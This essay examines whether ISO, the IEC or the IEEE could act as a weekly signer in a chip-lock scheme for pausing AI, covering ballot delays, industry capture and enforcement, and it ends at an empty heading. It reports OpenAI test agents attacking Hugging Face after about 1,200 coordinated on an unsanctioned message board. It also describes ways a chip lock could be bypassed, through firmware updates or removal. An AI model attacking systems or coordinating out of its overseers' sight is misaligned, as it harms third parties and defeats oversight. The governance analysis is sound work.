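The IEEE's standards board meets quarterly and must approve each new project. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires committees to submit requests at least 40 days before the first three meetings of the year and 50 days before the last. If the meetings were evenly spaced, a request ready on a random day would wait about 12 weeks for a decision on average, and one that just missed a deadline would wait about 19. An approved project then has four years, or 208 weekly signing rounds, to finish, and the board can extend it.

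When a draft is ready, a group of IEEE members or companies votes on it. At least 75 percent of the group must return a ballot, and at least 75 percent of those voting yes or no must approve. The first ballot normally lasts at least 30 days. If the draft changes or someone casts a new negative vote with comments, the group votes again, for at least 10 days each time. The result then goes back to the standards board. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a review committee examines the proposed standard before the board does, and the board's secretary has four weeks after a meeting to publish the board's resolutions.

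Even without a ballot, an IEEE committee could not easily make a public decision about danger. Its public statements must carry a disclaimer that they represent only the committee, and the IEEE's lawyers must approve in writing any statement that addresses safety. Refusing to sign an authorization would be a very consequential safety statement, so the IEEE would presumably want at least as much legal review for it and would need lawyers on call every week.

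### What the emergency clauses cover

The Directives' rules on developing standards, holding meetings and hearing appeals include no emergency procedure. The closest provision is a clause on the role of the chief executives, which lets committees deviate from the procedures only if the chief executive of ISO or the IEC, or a technical management board, authorizes it. In practice this lets a few people shorten a ballot or waive a notice period, and the clause sets no test for when they may do so.

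This power covers how a committee makes a decision and leaves the decision to the members. A chief executive could presumably approve a one-week ballot on a draft, but the clause would not let them adopt the draft if the members voted against it. The power also applies only to procedures for technical work, which means preparing standards and related documents. ISO and the IEC would need a new power, probably in their statutes, before an officer could withhold a signature. Without that power, the owner of an idle data centre could argue in a Swiss court that the officer had no authority.

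A few other provisions could help in an emergency, but they are narrow. A committee can answer an urgent question about a published standard within four weeks of accepting the question, as long as the answer does not change any requirement. Ad hoc groups are exempt from the usual notice periods for meetings, so experts could meet within a day to assess an incident, but they could only advise.

The IEEE manual does not appear to have a clause for speeding up technical decisions in an emergency. The IEEE standards board can discipline its committees, and in 2006 it suspended a working group on mobile broadband, but that power also concerns how standards are made.

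### How long committees have taken

SC 42 has been slow, but not unusually so. One of its first projects was ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary of AI concepts. The committee first met in April 2018, and ISO and the IEC published the vocabulary 51 months later, in July 2022. Under the new rules, the project would have come close to automatic cancellation even with an extension.

Deciding whether to sign an authorization should take a committee less time than defining AI terms did, because writing a vocabulary involves thousands of small choices and a signature involves only one. The delay is better evidence of how long it would take to write the criteria for signing. A committee that needed four years to define AI terms could not be expected to write a test for catastrophic risk during a crisis.

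The EU's AI Act shows how late standards can delay a law. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures, which included letting a small group finish the most delayed drafts and letting a draft that passed its enquiry skip the final vote. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, and the missing standards were one of the main arguments for postponing them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the new dates are December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

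European legislators could respond to late standards by moving the date, but the chip's deadline in Buterin's scheme could not be moved. If the signers were waiting for a late document, they would have to sign without it or let the hardware stop. Standards bodies can shorten their own procedures under pressure, as CEN and CENELEC did, but they did so nearly six months after the deadline had passed, and skipping a final vote saves only weeks.

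The economist Timothy Simcoe offered an explanation for delays of this kind in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012). He studied the IETF from 1993 to 2003, when the internet was changing from an academic network into a business and the time from a first draft to a finished specification roughly doubled. Commercial conflict may have caused the slowdown, but the technology was also becoming more complicated, so Simcoe needed a way to separate the two effects.

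Simcoe compared the formal standards and informational documents produced by the same IETF working groups. Companies have less reason to fight over an informational document, because the IETF does not endorse it as a standard. He measured commercial involvement by comparing the number of company e-mail addresses on the groups' mailing lists with the number from universities and similar institutions, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Formal standards took longer in groups with more commercial participants, but informational documents did not show the same effect. Complexity alone should have delayed both, so Simcoe concluded that much of the delay came from disputes over who would gain from a standard.

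Simcoe's result suggests that a committee would find it even harder to agree on stopping AI hardware than on an internet protocol, because far more would be at stake. The comparison is inexact because IETF groups had no weekly deadline and could keep arguing until they found a compromise, while a signer can only sign or refuse. With a fixed deadline, the disputes that slowed the IETF would probably cause deadlocks and missed signatures.

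### What standards bodies did during COVID-19

The best evidence that standards bodies can move quickly comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In December 2020, ISO published ISO/PAS 45005, guidance on working safely during the pandemic. It used the publicly available specification route and could draw on guidance that national bodies had already written. This was very fast for an international document. But it still came nine months after the World Health Organization had described the outbreak as a pandemic, long enough for a key holder that signs weekly to make about 39 decisions.

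National bodies were much quicker. France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020, and AFNOR, the French national body, published a specification for making simple fabric masks before the end of the month. A European version followed in June. AFNOR could act this quickly because its document had less formal status than a French standard and did not need the full consensus procedure.

The pandemic work also had an advantage that a decision on AI would lack. Almost everyone wanted masks and safe workplaces, and a manufacturer who disliked the French specification could ignore it. A country that opposed an AI pause would have a strong reason to use the consensus procedure to obstruct it.

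### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage give the following timeline. The dates for a ballot are calculated from the Directives:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents carry out the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it |
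| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organizations publish detailed reports |
| 12 October | A 12-week ballot that opened on 20 July would close |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to work out who was responsible. A 12-week ballot would have taken more than nine times as long, and it could not sensibly have opened until then. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) scheduled an online survey of its members about future standards topics from 29 June to 21 August, which is longer than the time between the attack and the publication of the detailed reports.

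A weekly signature would not have stopped the attack either, because the attack lasted three days and a signature already issued stays valid for the rest of the week. Withholding the next signature could have stopped whatever came after the attack. A signer would have faced five or six decisions between 20 July and 26 August, all before the detailed evidence was public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and one of the two outside organizations, then reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined the attack.

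Few signers would have shut down the world's AI hardware over this incident, since OpenAI moved to contain its agents as soon as it identified them. But it shows that in an emergency, the developer would probably hold most of the evidence, outsiders would need weeks to check it, and the signer would have to decide before they finished.

### Missed weeks

A slow procedure also increases the risk of accidental shutdowns. If each signer misses 1 percent of weeks, requiring all three signatures already creates a 79 percent chance of an accidental stop each year. If any two signatures were enough, the chance would be about 1.5 percent, because at least two signers would have to miss the same week. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent, in each of the year's 52 weeks.

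A committee that had to vote each time would probably miss more than 1 percent of weeks. If the standards body missed 5 percent and the other two signers still missed 1 percent each, the chance of an accidental stop in a year would rise to about 98 percent under a rule requiring all three signatures and 5.5 percent under a rule requiring two.

If the standards body signed nothing during a 12-week ballot, the three-signature rule would stop the hardware for 12 weeks. Under the two-signature rule, the hardware could keep running only if both of the other signers signed every week. If each missed 1 percent of its weekly signatures, the chance of at least one miss during those 12 weeks would be about 21 percent (1 − 0.99²⁴). A standards body with a key therefore could not wait for its ordinary ballots and would have to vote every week, delegate the decision, or keep signing by default.

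### Voting every week

A committee could feasibly vote every week. At an online meeting, it can decide most questions by a simple majority of the participating members that vote. The secretariat must give eight weeks' notice, but it could announce a year of meetings at once. Noon in London would be a tolerable hour for most members, since in January it is 7 a.m. in Washington and 11 p.m. in Canberra.

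The rule on documents is a more serious obstacle. Members should receive papers for decision six weeks before a meeting, and the committee can consider later ones only if every participating member present agrees. An incident report from the week before the meeting would be late, so one delegation could keep the committee from acting on it. The chief executives could waive the rule, but members would then vote on evidence most of them had no time to check.

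Weekly votes would also leave national bodies no time to consult companies, researchers and officials at home, as they are supposed to do before taking a position. The Directives discourage delegates from raising substantial points for the first time at a meeting, because other delegations cannot consult anyone before responding. With a week between votes, a delegate would either follow standing government instructions or give a personal opinion.

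Smaller countries would probably drop out if the committee met weekly. A participating member counts as persistently inactive if it misses two committee meetings in a row and has no experts in the technical work, which could then happen within two weeks. If it stayed inactive after a reminder, it would become an observer and lose its committee vote. Delegations cannot vote by proxy, and the general voting rule sets no quorum, so a few well-staffed countries could decide the outcome. A tie would produce no decision, because the chair has no vote and the rules send the question back for discussion.

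### Delegating to an officer

An officer, or a small panel on call, could easily decide within a week. The closest precedent is the WHO, whose director-general decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency after hearing from a committee of experts. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus, and its members were divided. It met again on 30 January, eight days after the first meeting began, and the director-general declared an emergency that day.

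The WHO's director-general can declare an international public health emergency under a treaty that binds almost every country, but governments decide how to respond. An ISO officer would have no such treaty, and withholding a signature would stop the hardware directly.

Delegation would also remove most of the reason for choosing ISO. The American and Chinese national bodies would help choose the person who decides but would not vote on the decision itself. Governments would fight over that appointment, and the person appointed would be much easier to threaten or sanction than a committee of 49 countries.

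### Signing until a ballot orders a stop

The standards body could instead have an operator sign by default until members voted to stop. National bodies would have time to consult, but the key would be almost useless in a fast emergency, because the operator would sign eight more times during even an eight-week ballot. The arrangement would suit a danger that grew over a year or more, if members could agree about the danger while it was still growing.

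The default also decides which side a blocking minority helps. Suppose all 49 members of SC 42 voted under the rules for an enquiry draft. Thirteen countries could keep AI development running against the wishes of the other 36 if stopping required approval, or shut it down if continuing required approval. This has never mattered much to ISO and the IEC, because a failed ballot usually just delays a document.

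A better arrangement would let an officer withhold signatures for up to 12 weeks while national bodies voted on whether to continue the pause. The ballot would open on the first day, and signing would resume automatically unless members confirmed the pause. The first decision would take days, and members would control any pause that lasted longer than the ballot. A slow procedure is much better suited to extending a pause than to starting one, since Buterin's soft pause is meant to last one to two years.

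ISO and the IEC would need new rules for both parts, and the officer would still have enormous power for 12 weeks. The rules would also have to prevent the officer from renewing the pause on the same evidence.

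## Whether the committees are independent of the firms they would stop

An officer could withhold a signature within days, but companies facing a shutdown would care a great deal about who the officer was and how members voted afterwards. Many people on AI standards committees work for companies that make AI chips, rent them out or train models on them. Standards bodies have rules to stop one interest from controlling a committee, but they don't try to keep the industry out, because they need its engineers. Companies and an intelligence agency have influenced committees to serve their own purposes, though committees have sometimes stopped them.

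### How companies gain influence in ISO and the IEC

A company has no vote in ISO or the IEC, so it works through national bodies. It pays a membership fee in a country where it has an office and puts an employee on the national committee that mirrors SC 42. That committee agrees on the country's position and chooses its delegates. A multinational can do this wherever it has a branch, while a small company can usually afford to do so only in its home country.

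The company also gains influence in the working groups, where experts write the drafts. Under the ISO/IEC rules, these experts speak for themselves rather than for their countries, so a company with employees from four delegations has four people speaking in the group. The rules leave each national body to balance interests within its own country, and they do not appear to limit how many experts one company may have across delegations.

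Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) shows how this works in Europe, where national bodies also send delegations to JTC 21, the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act. The observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, interviewed more than ten people active in the work. One recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make much the same point, then realizing that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The Irish body and Microsoft co-hosted a plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, shortly before the EU adopted the Act.

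A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee agreed on, so this does not give Microsoft control of three votes. But a head of delegation can choose when to ask a question and how firmly to object. Consultants are harder to track because they need not declare their clients. The observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay them to take part in countries where the companies have no office.

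Companies can also afford to do the work. Mueller and Yoo note that large companies employ specialists who follow every proposal and submit many of their own. An officer on one national AI committee told the observatory that about 20 people really kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

The observatory found 143 people who appeared to belong to JTC 21:

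| Employer or interest | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others (by subtraction) | 29 | 20% |

The observatory found the committee members in its sample mainly by searching LinkedIn for the committee's name, then added people whom colleagues or conference pages described as members. This was probably the best method available, since CEN and CENELEC don't publish a membership list and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal each other's affiliations. But it missed many people. The European Commission spoke of more than 200 experts at the time, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives a figure of over 300, so the sample may cover less than half of the committee. The sample may also be biased, because consultants have more reason than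 civil servants to advertise their committee work online, though the observatory saw no reason to expect bias.

In February 2026, however, the European Commission told the EU's Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that a questionnaire launched in March 2025 had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. A year earlier, it had told the observatory that industry was still the majority. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform, and the Commission did not say in its reply how many members responded.

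The two counts may be compatible. If consultants described themselves as independent, 62 percent of the observatory's sample (89 of 143) would be non-corporate. The disagreement would then be about whom the consultants work for, which can't be determined from either count.

The national committees that decide how countries vote look more corporate. By the observatory's count, industry has more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society has 4 percent of the French seats and two of the 89 British ones.

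The committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so even the Commission cannot look up who employs them. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman wrote that important transparency issues remained and asked to meet officials by mid-June. The outcome does not appear to be public. A body that could switch off data centres would need to publish far more about its members.

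### What little is public about SC 42

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for SC 42. The latest figures the observatory could find for ISO as a whole came from a 2004 study, 14 years before SC 42 first met. In that study, industry and consultants together made up half of the participants, and non-governmental organizations made up 3 percent. People who had worked at both the European and international levels told the observatory that the international committee was almost entirely Big Tech, but some of them had a reason to say so because they were trying to keep the European work separate from it.

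In January 2025, according to the observatory, SC 42's American chair was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm, and the conveners of its working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. An officer's nationality is therefore a poor guide to whose interests they might share. Nvidia designs most of the chips that a lock would disable, and Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative. A convener judges when a working group has reached consensus, so a chip maker's employee could make that judgement about a standard for chip locks.

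There is some evidence that SC 42's membership affects what it writes. One expert told the observatory that lobbying by technology companies often kept ISO/IEC documents to recommendations, since requirements cost companies money. The Commission also found ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee edited, unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management. One reason was that the standard covers risk to the organization, whereas the Act covers risk to people's health, safety and rights.

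This may not be capture, because ISO's management standards have long treated risk from the organization's point of view. But if a committee used its customary definition of risk in a signing rule, the effect would be the same, because the signers could weigh a danger to the public against the profits of the companies creating it.

### The IEEE and the 802.20 wireless group

On IEEE projects where individuals vote, a company that sends 20 people has 20 votes. Where organizations vote, it has one.

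The IEEE forbids "dominance", which American standards bodies define as using superior leverage, strength or representation to shut out fair consideration of other views. Under the balance benchmark set by ANSI, which accredits the IEEE's procedures, no single interest should hold more than a third of the seats on a group writing a safety standard, or a majority on any other group. JTC 21 does not have to follow ANSI's rules, but companies alone made up 38 percent of the observatory's sample, more than the one-third benchmark for safety standards.

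The IEEE's best-known dominance case began in its 802.20 working group, which was writing a mobile broadband standard. Qualcomm supported the project, while Intel and Motorola supported a rival technology, WiMAX. According to Urgent Communications' *A Battle Royale* (2006), the group narrowed its choice in January 2006 to a joint proposal from Qualcomm and Kyocera. An Intel engineer then alleged that at least 20 consultants were voting improperly as a bloc. The proposal won majorities in March and May, and Intel and Motorola appealed.

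A column in Fierce Network said that Qualcomm held an estimated two-thirds to three-quarters of the votes, but didn't say who made the estimate. The chairman called himself an independent consultant, but an analyst in Next TV's *802.20 Standards Work Group Halted at IEEE* said he had acknowledged consulting for Qualcomm.

On 8 June 2006 the IEEE's standards board suspended the 802.20 working group. In the memo *Status of 802.20*, the board's chairman, Mills (2006), gave as the main reasons the unusual number of disputes and a preliminary investigation that had found a lack of transparency, possible dominance and other irregularities. The memo does not name Qualcomm. In September the board replaced all of the group's officers, dissolved its ballot groups and made participants disclose their "true affiliations" at each meeting. Participants had to name anyone who had directly or indirectly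 asked or paid them to take part, according to RCR Wireless' *20 working group officers dismissed after in-fighting about standard*.

The chairman of the parent committee said in 2007 that concerns about dominance had continued despite these measures, according to Microwave Journal. That July the IEEE gave each organization a single vote (Murph, 2007). The group then agreed, with no votes against, to ballot its draft, but the ballot went ten in favour and four against, and IEEE minutes record 1,785 comments to resolve. The IEEE approved the standard in 2008, but it never became commercially important.

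The IEEE deserves credit for acting against a group that was about to deliver a finished standard and for dismissing the group's leaders. But it acted after a competitor with large engineering and legal departments had complained for months. Qualcomm in turn accused Intel and Motorola of stalling the work to protect WiMAX. If nearly every large company on a committee wanted the same result, there might be no such competitor to complain.

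The remedy would also be dangerous if the committee held a key. The IEEE took 404 days to go from suspending the group to changing its voting rule. A suspended committee cannot sign, so under a three-signature rule the suspension would have stopped the hardware. A company or government that wanted a pause could then get one by making a credible complaint of dominance.

### OOXML and the new voters

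The most disputed case in ISO and the IEC concerned Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format of Microsoft Office. ISO and the IEC had approved a rival format, OpenDocument, in 2006, and some governments were considering requiring their offices to use a standardized format. Microsoft submitted OOXML to an industry association, Ecma International, which approved it in December 2006 and passed it to JTC 1 for fast-track adoption. The fast track skipped the drafting stages and put a text of about 6,000 pages to a five-month ballot.

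In the weeks before that ballot closed on 2 September 2007, 11 countries became participating members of JTC 1, raising the total from 30 to 41. Several had shown little earlier interest in its work, and most of them voted for OOXML. National bodies also gained late members. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the relevant committee shortly before its vote. A Microsoft employee had e-mailed partners suggesting they would receive marketing support for joining and voting yes. Microsoft called the e-mail a mistake. The Swedish body annulled the vote because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained.

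Even so, OOXML failed the first ballot:

| | Participating members in favour | All votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | At least 66.7% | No more than 25% |
| September 2007 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 of 69 (26%) |
| March 2008 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

National bodies had sent about 3,500 comments, many of them duplicates. After a week-long meeting in Geneva to settle the comments, countries could change their votes, and enough did for OOXML to pass. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and the IEC rejected the appeals in August 2008 and published the standard that November.

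The new members may have decided the result. If nine of the 24 votes in favour came from newcomers, the format would have had 15 of 23 votes without them, or 65 percent, and would have failed. This was less clearly capture by one company, since IBM and other supporters of OpenDocument were also lobbying national bodies against OOXML. The first ballot also forced Microsoft and Ecma to accept many changes. But both sides had learned that they could influence a committee at little expense by joining it.

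The effect on later ballots matters more for a key. Many of the new members also joined the subcommittee for document formats and then stopped voting. Under the rules of the time, a ballot counted only if at least half of the participating members returned it, and later in 2007 the subcommittee's secretariat complained that ballots on unrelated projects were failing for lack of votes. A company that recruited members to win one decision about chips could unintentionally leave a committee unable to make the next one.

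### A random number generator with a possible back door

Governments can also influence a standard through its technical details. Cryptographic software needs unpredictable numbers to create private keys. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, designed Dual_EC_DRBG to generate such numbers. Ashur and Luykx point out in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that ISO standardized it in November 2005, before NIST did.

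The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which anyone can multiply a point by a number but nobody can feasibly work backwards to find the number. It runs as follows:

1. The generator keeps a secret number *s*.
2. It calculates the point *sQ* and outputs most of that point's first coordinate, leaving out 16 bits.
3. It also calculates *sP*, whose first coordinate becomes the next *s*.

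Whoever chose the two points could have chosen them so that *P* = *dQ* for some number *d* known only to them. That person could recover *sQ* from one output by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. Multiplying it by *d* gives *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, which contains the next secret number. The person could then use a little more output to check which guess was right, and predict everything the generator will produce.

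Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in August 2007. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had become the standard's sole editor and had described the process as "a challenge in finesse". NIST then advised against using the generator, almost eight years after ISO had published it. The NSA has never confirmed that it knew *d*, but few cryptographers now doubt that the generator was a back door.

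This case matters most for the seemingly modest option in which a standards body only writes the criteria. If a signing standard allowed a generator like this one, an agency that knew the secret number might be able to work out the signer's private key and forge authorizations. Chips would accept the forgeries because the signatures would be mathematically valid. One country's data centres could then keep running even after the members had voted to withhold authorization and published their decision.

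Outsiders did find the weakness in less than two years, and the standard offered other generators. But NIST kept the generator after the finding was published, and dropped it only after the leak made the suspicion a public scandal. A chip maker would also find it harder than a software company to replace a bad component, because the component would be part of the hardware.

### The defeat of Simon and Speck

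The Dual_EC affair made cryptographers on the same ISO/IEC committee, SC 27, much less trusting. In autumn 2014 the American national body proposed two more NSA designs, Simon and Speck, for a standard on encryption in small devices. NSA employees who had helped design the ciphers became the project's editors, which put them in charge of responding to objections.

Experts from several countries asked why the designers had chosen the number of rounds, which is how many times each cipher scrambles the data. More rounds make a cipher slower but harder to break. The designers gave no explanation until 2017, four years after publishing the ciphers, and critics found that the explanation mostly cited other people's research. At a meeting in Berlin that October, the editors refused to say whether the NSA knew of attacks that academics had not discovered. However, the NSA told the committee in a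 statement that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit the ciphers.

National bodies voted three times on whether the text could leave the committee stage:

| Ballot closed | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Later in 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The second ballot reached the usual two-thirds threshold, but the objections were still unresolved, so the committee tried again. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four voted for another draft and four abstained. SC 27 later confirmed the cancellation. Its working group said that the necessary confidence was lacking, but that it was not passing judgement on the ciphers' security.

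This is the best evidence that ISO/IEC committees can resist powerful members. The NSA lost even though it had far more expertise than most delegations and its own staff were editing the text. Most of the detailed accounts come from experts who opposed the ciphers, but the votes leave little doubt that opposition was broad.

The victory was narrow, though. One more vote in favour in the first ballot would have made the result 16 of 24, exactly two-thirds, and 26 countries had abstained. A campaign to recruit new members like the one over OOXML could easily have changed the numbers. The opponents were also unusually well placed. Many were academic cryptographers with no product to sell, they had just learned what the NSA might have done with Dual_EC, and they had three and a half years to press their case.

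The ciphers still entered ISO standards after the cancellation. That October a different subcommittee, SC 31, published a standard for using Simon in radio identification tags (ISO, 2018). It also published one for Speck, and a new edition of the Simon standard came out in March 2026 (ISO, 2026). Tag makers may simply have wanted a very light cipher. But a government that failed to get a weak lock design through one committee could try another, so a chip scheme would have to name the exact standard that signers and manufacturers must follow.

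### Which companies would want a signature

Mueller and Yoo argue that critics exaggerate corporate control of AI standards, because chip makers, cloud providers and model developers have competing interests and can check one another. That depends on the kind of authorization. The likely preferences are:

| Company | Weekly signature for every chip | Refusal of one rival's licence |
|---|---|---|
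| Chip makers | Want it signed, since customers would not buy chips that may stand idle | Lose orders, unless the rival uses another maker's chips |
| Cloud providers | Want it signed | Lose rent if the rival is a tenant |
| Leading model developers | Want it signed | Gain customers and time |
| Developers that are behind | Divided, since a pause would also stop the leaders | Gain if the rival is ahead of them |
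| Owners of older chips without locks | Gain from a refusal, because their chips become scarce | Gain if the rival has to rent their chips |
| Makers of phones and laptops | May gain from a refusal, because the lock exempts consumer devices | Little effect |

The companies with the most people on standards committees would nearly all want the same thing from Buterin's weekly signature, so competition would do little to check them. The 802.20 case suggests that the IEEE would be slow to notice a problem if no large company complained.

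Offline licensing reverses this. Each refusal would hurt one company and help its competitors, so competitors would have a reason to watch for favouritism, supply damaging evidence about each other, demand stricter audits for a rival's data centre and appeal when it passed. Such conduct could expose an American standards body itself to antitrust claims, as the Hydrolevel judgment showed.

### Why a key is worth more than a standard

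A company that loses a vote on a standard can usually sell its product another way. In August 2006, while the IEEE had suspended work on 802.20, Sprint chose WiMAX for its mobile broadband network and planned to spend about $2.5 billion on it over two years. Supporters of OpenDocument kept using their format after ISO approved Microsoft's. If a committee refused to unlock a company's chips, the company could not work around the decision in this way.

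Invented but plausible numbers illustrate how cheap it would be to influence a key holder. Suppose a company owns 100,000 AI chips that cost $30,000 each and writes them off over five years. Each idle week would cost it about $11.5 million in depreciation, plus any lost sales. If a consultant costs $200,000 a year, the company could pay 20 of them, the number in Intel's complaint about 802.20, for $4 million a year. It would recover that money if they prevented a stop of two and a half days.

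Industry control of one signer would do less harm under the three-signature rule, because either of the other two signers could still impose a pause by withholding its signature. Under a two-signature rule, both would have to withhold theirs.

Under the three-signature rule, as with government orders to signers, control by someone who wanted a pause would be worse. That would most likely be a government whose own AI companies were behind, or one with many unlocked chips, but it might also be a group of companies with little to lose from a pause.

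Letting an officer pause for up to 12 weeks, with members then voting on an extension, would protect against this, but it would also give the industry an opening. If the extension needed the same majorities as an enquiry draft, 13 countries could end the pause. A company could try to end it without bribing anyone, by having its employees argue on 13 national committees that the evidence was too weak. Many multinationals have offices in far more countries than that.

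### Separating the experts from the decision

The obvious remedy is to exclude people with a financial interest. When the Ombudsman asked the Commission about conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, it replied that such rules would bar AI providers from JTC 21 and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a reasonable argument for letting providers help write technical requirements, which users can comment on before they take effect, but a poor one for letting them help decide whether they may continue to operate.

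A chip scheme could let company experts write the clauses on key protection and metering, and give evidence during an incident, but bar them from deciding whether to sign. Those clauses would still need outside review, as Dual_EC shows. The scheme could require the people who decide to have no recent income from AI developers, chip makers or cloud providers, and to declare any government post. ISO could adapt the IEEE's rule on disclosing true affiliations and publish the disclosures. It could also make new members wait a year before voting on a pause, to prevent a last-minute rush to join like the one over OOXML.

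As a different safeguard, Mueller and Yoo suggest that AI standards bodies require consensus within each stakeholder group. This would protect civil society from being outvoted on a document, but it would give AI developers a veto over a pause.

Money would still be a problem even under good rules. The EU gives four organizations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers a total of about €4.2 million a year for all their work on standards, and AI is a small part of that work. The total is roughly what 20 consultants would cost in the example above. A signer that wanted independent experts on call every week would have to pay them itself, perhaps out of the flat fee on chips.

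## Whether anyone would have to obey

Even a signer that decided quickly and independently of the industry would need a way to enforce its decisions. Standards are voluntary, and companies adopt them mostly for market reasons, as Mueller and Yoo point out. A chip lock might change this, because the hardware would stop whether or not its owner accepted the signer's authority. But companies and governments could remove the lock, and courts could hold the signer responsible for losses from stopped hardware.

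### How voluntary standards gain force

A legislature can make a standard compulsory by citing it in a law. By the early 1980s, 46 American states had used such laws to make boiler owners follow the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Laws often cite a particular edition, in which case the standards committee cannot change the legal requirement by revising the standard.

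The EU's AI Act gives standards a weaker kind of force. If a high-risk system meets a "harmonised" European standard, regulators presume that it meets the parts of the Act that the standard covers. This presumption applies only after the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and European standards bodies must adopt an ISO/IEC standard before it can qualify. Companies may comply another way, but they then have to show that their method works. If the standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own specifications.

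Trade rules bind governments rather than companies. In 2002 Peru won a case against the European Union, which had reserved the name "sardines" for one species found mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed sellers to use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, and the World Trade Organization's judges ruled that the EU should have based its rule on that standard. The EU changed the rule the next year. If it had refused, Peru could have sought permission to retaliate against European exports. Since December 2019 the organization has had too few judges to hear appeals, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing.

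Contracts and certificates apply directly to companies. A buyer can contractually require a supplier to meet a standard, and a court will enforce that requirement. A certifier can withdraw a certificate, but the loss matters only if customers require certification.

In all of these cases, someone other than the standards committee reads the text and then makes the binding decision. Governments would find it much harder to promise in advance to obey whatever a signer decides each week.

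### What the lock depends on

Supporters of chip locks could reply that a signer needs no legal power, because the hardware carries out its decisions. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) builds a scheme on this idea. People affected by an AI agent spend a special currency to support or oppose letting it continue. If there is enough support, the system issues a signed licence that both expresses the decision and enforces it by releasing computing power to the agent.

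But Chandra and colleagues doubt that a commercial company would volunteer for a scheme that lets outsiders halt its product. They expect a regulator to require it, a cooperative to choose it for its own members, or a laboratory to use it as an internal check. To make it more attractive, they suggest limiting the legal liability of companies that stay within their authorization. They also leave catastrophic harm out of the scheme and rely on a safety limit that someone else sets. Their scheme therefore needs legal backing even for dangers much smaller than those that concern Buterin.

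Al Ramiah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a global pause, which they expect to collapse if the technology, the tracking of chips or the law is missing.

The chipmaker has the most direct power over the lock. It puts the signers' public keys into each chip, and if it can update the memory that holds them, it can replace them with its own. Permanent memory would protect the keys but not the program that checks signatures against them. Processors such as Nvidia's H100 accept new firmware that Nvidia has signed, so if the check ran in firmware, Nvidia could release a version that skipped it, and the chips would run without the signers' approval. A safer design would also require the signers to approve any change to the check, but engineers would then need their agreement to repair a faulty lock.

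A chipmaker could also stop putting the lock in new chips. If the world's AI compute doubled every year, the locked chips would be at most half of it after one year and a quarter after two. After about eight weeks, the signers could no longer cut compute by 90 percent, the lower end of Buterin's range. The chipmaker wouldn't need a committee's permission, and a product can become a standard through wide use. Mueller and Yoo give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which became a standard for training AI models because so many developers relied on it.

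A government could let chip owners remove the lock or help them do it. Inspectors might find traces of tampering, as Ansari hopes, but the same government could refuse them entry. The signers would keep their power over chips elsewhere, so a pause would affect only the countries that had complied.

The factories matter because a country that can make its own AI chips can make them without locks. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an opinion article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir writes that within a year of the United States restricting sales of advanced chips to China, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre processors for a Huawei phone. The restrictions were meant to prevent this. A phone processor is far less powerful than the best AI chips, so this is better evidence of China's determination than of its capacity.

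Even a small unlocked supply would weaken a long pause. Suppose unlocked chips made up 10 percent of the world's AI compute when the signers stopped signing. The pause would cut compute by 90 percent, just reaching Buterin's minimum. If the country making those chips doubled its stock every year while everyone else's stood idle, after two years it would be running 40 percent as much compute as the whole world had before the pause. Other governments probably wouldn't wait that long before removing their own locks.

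### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

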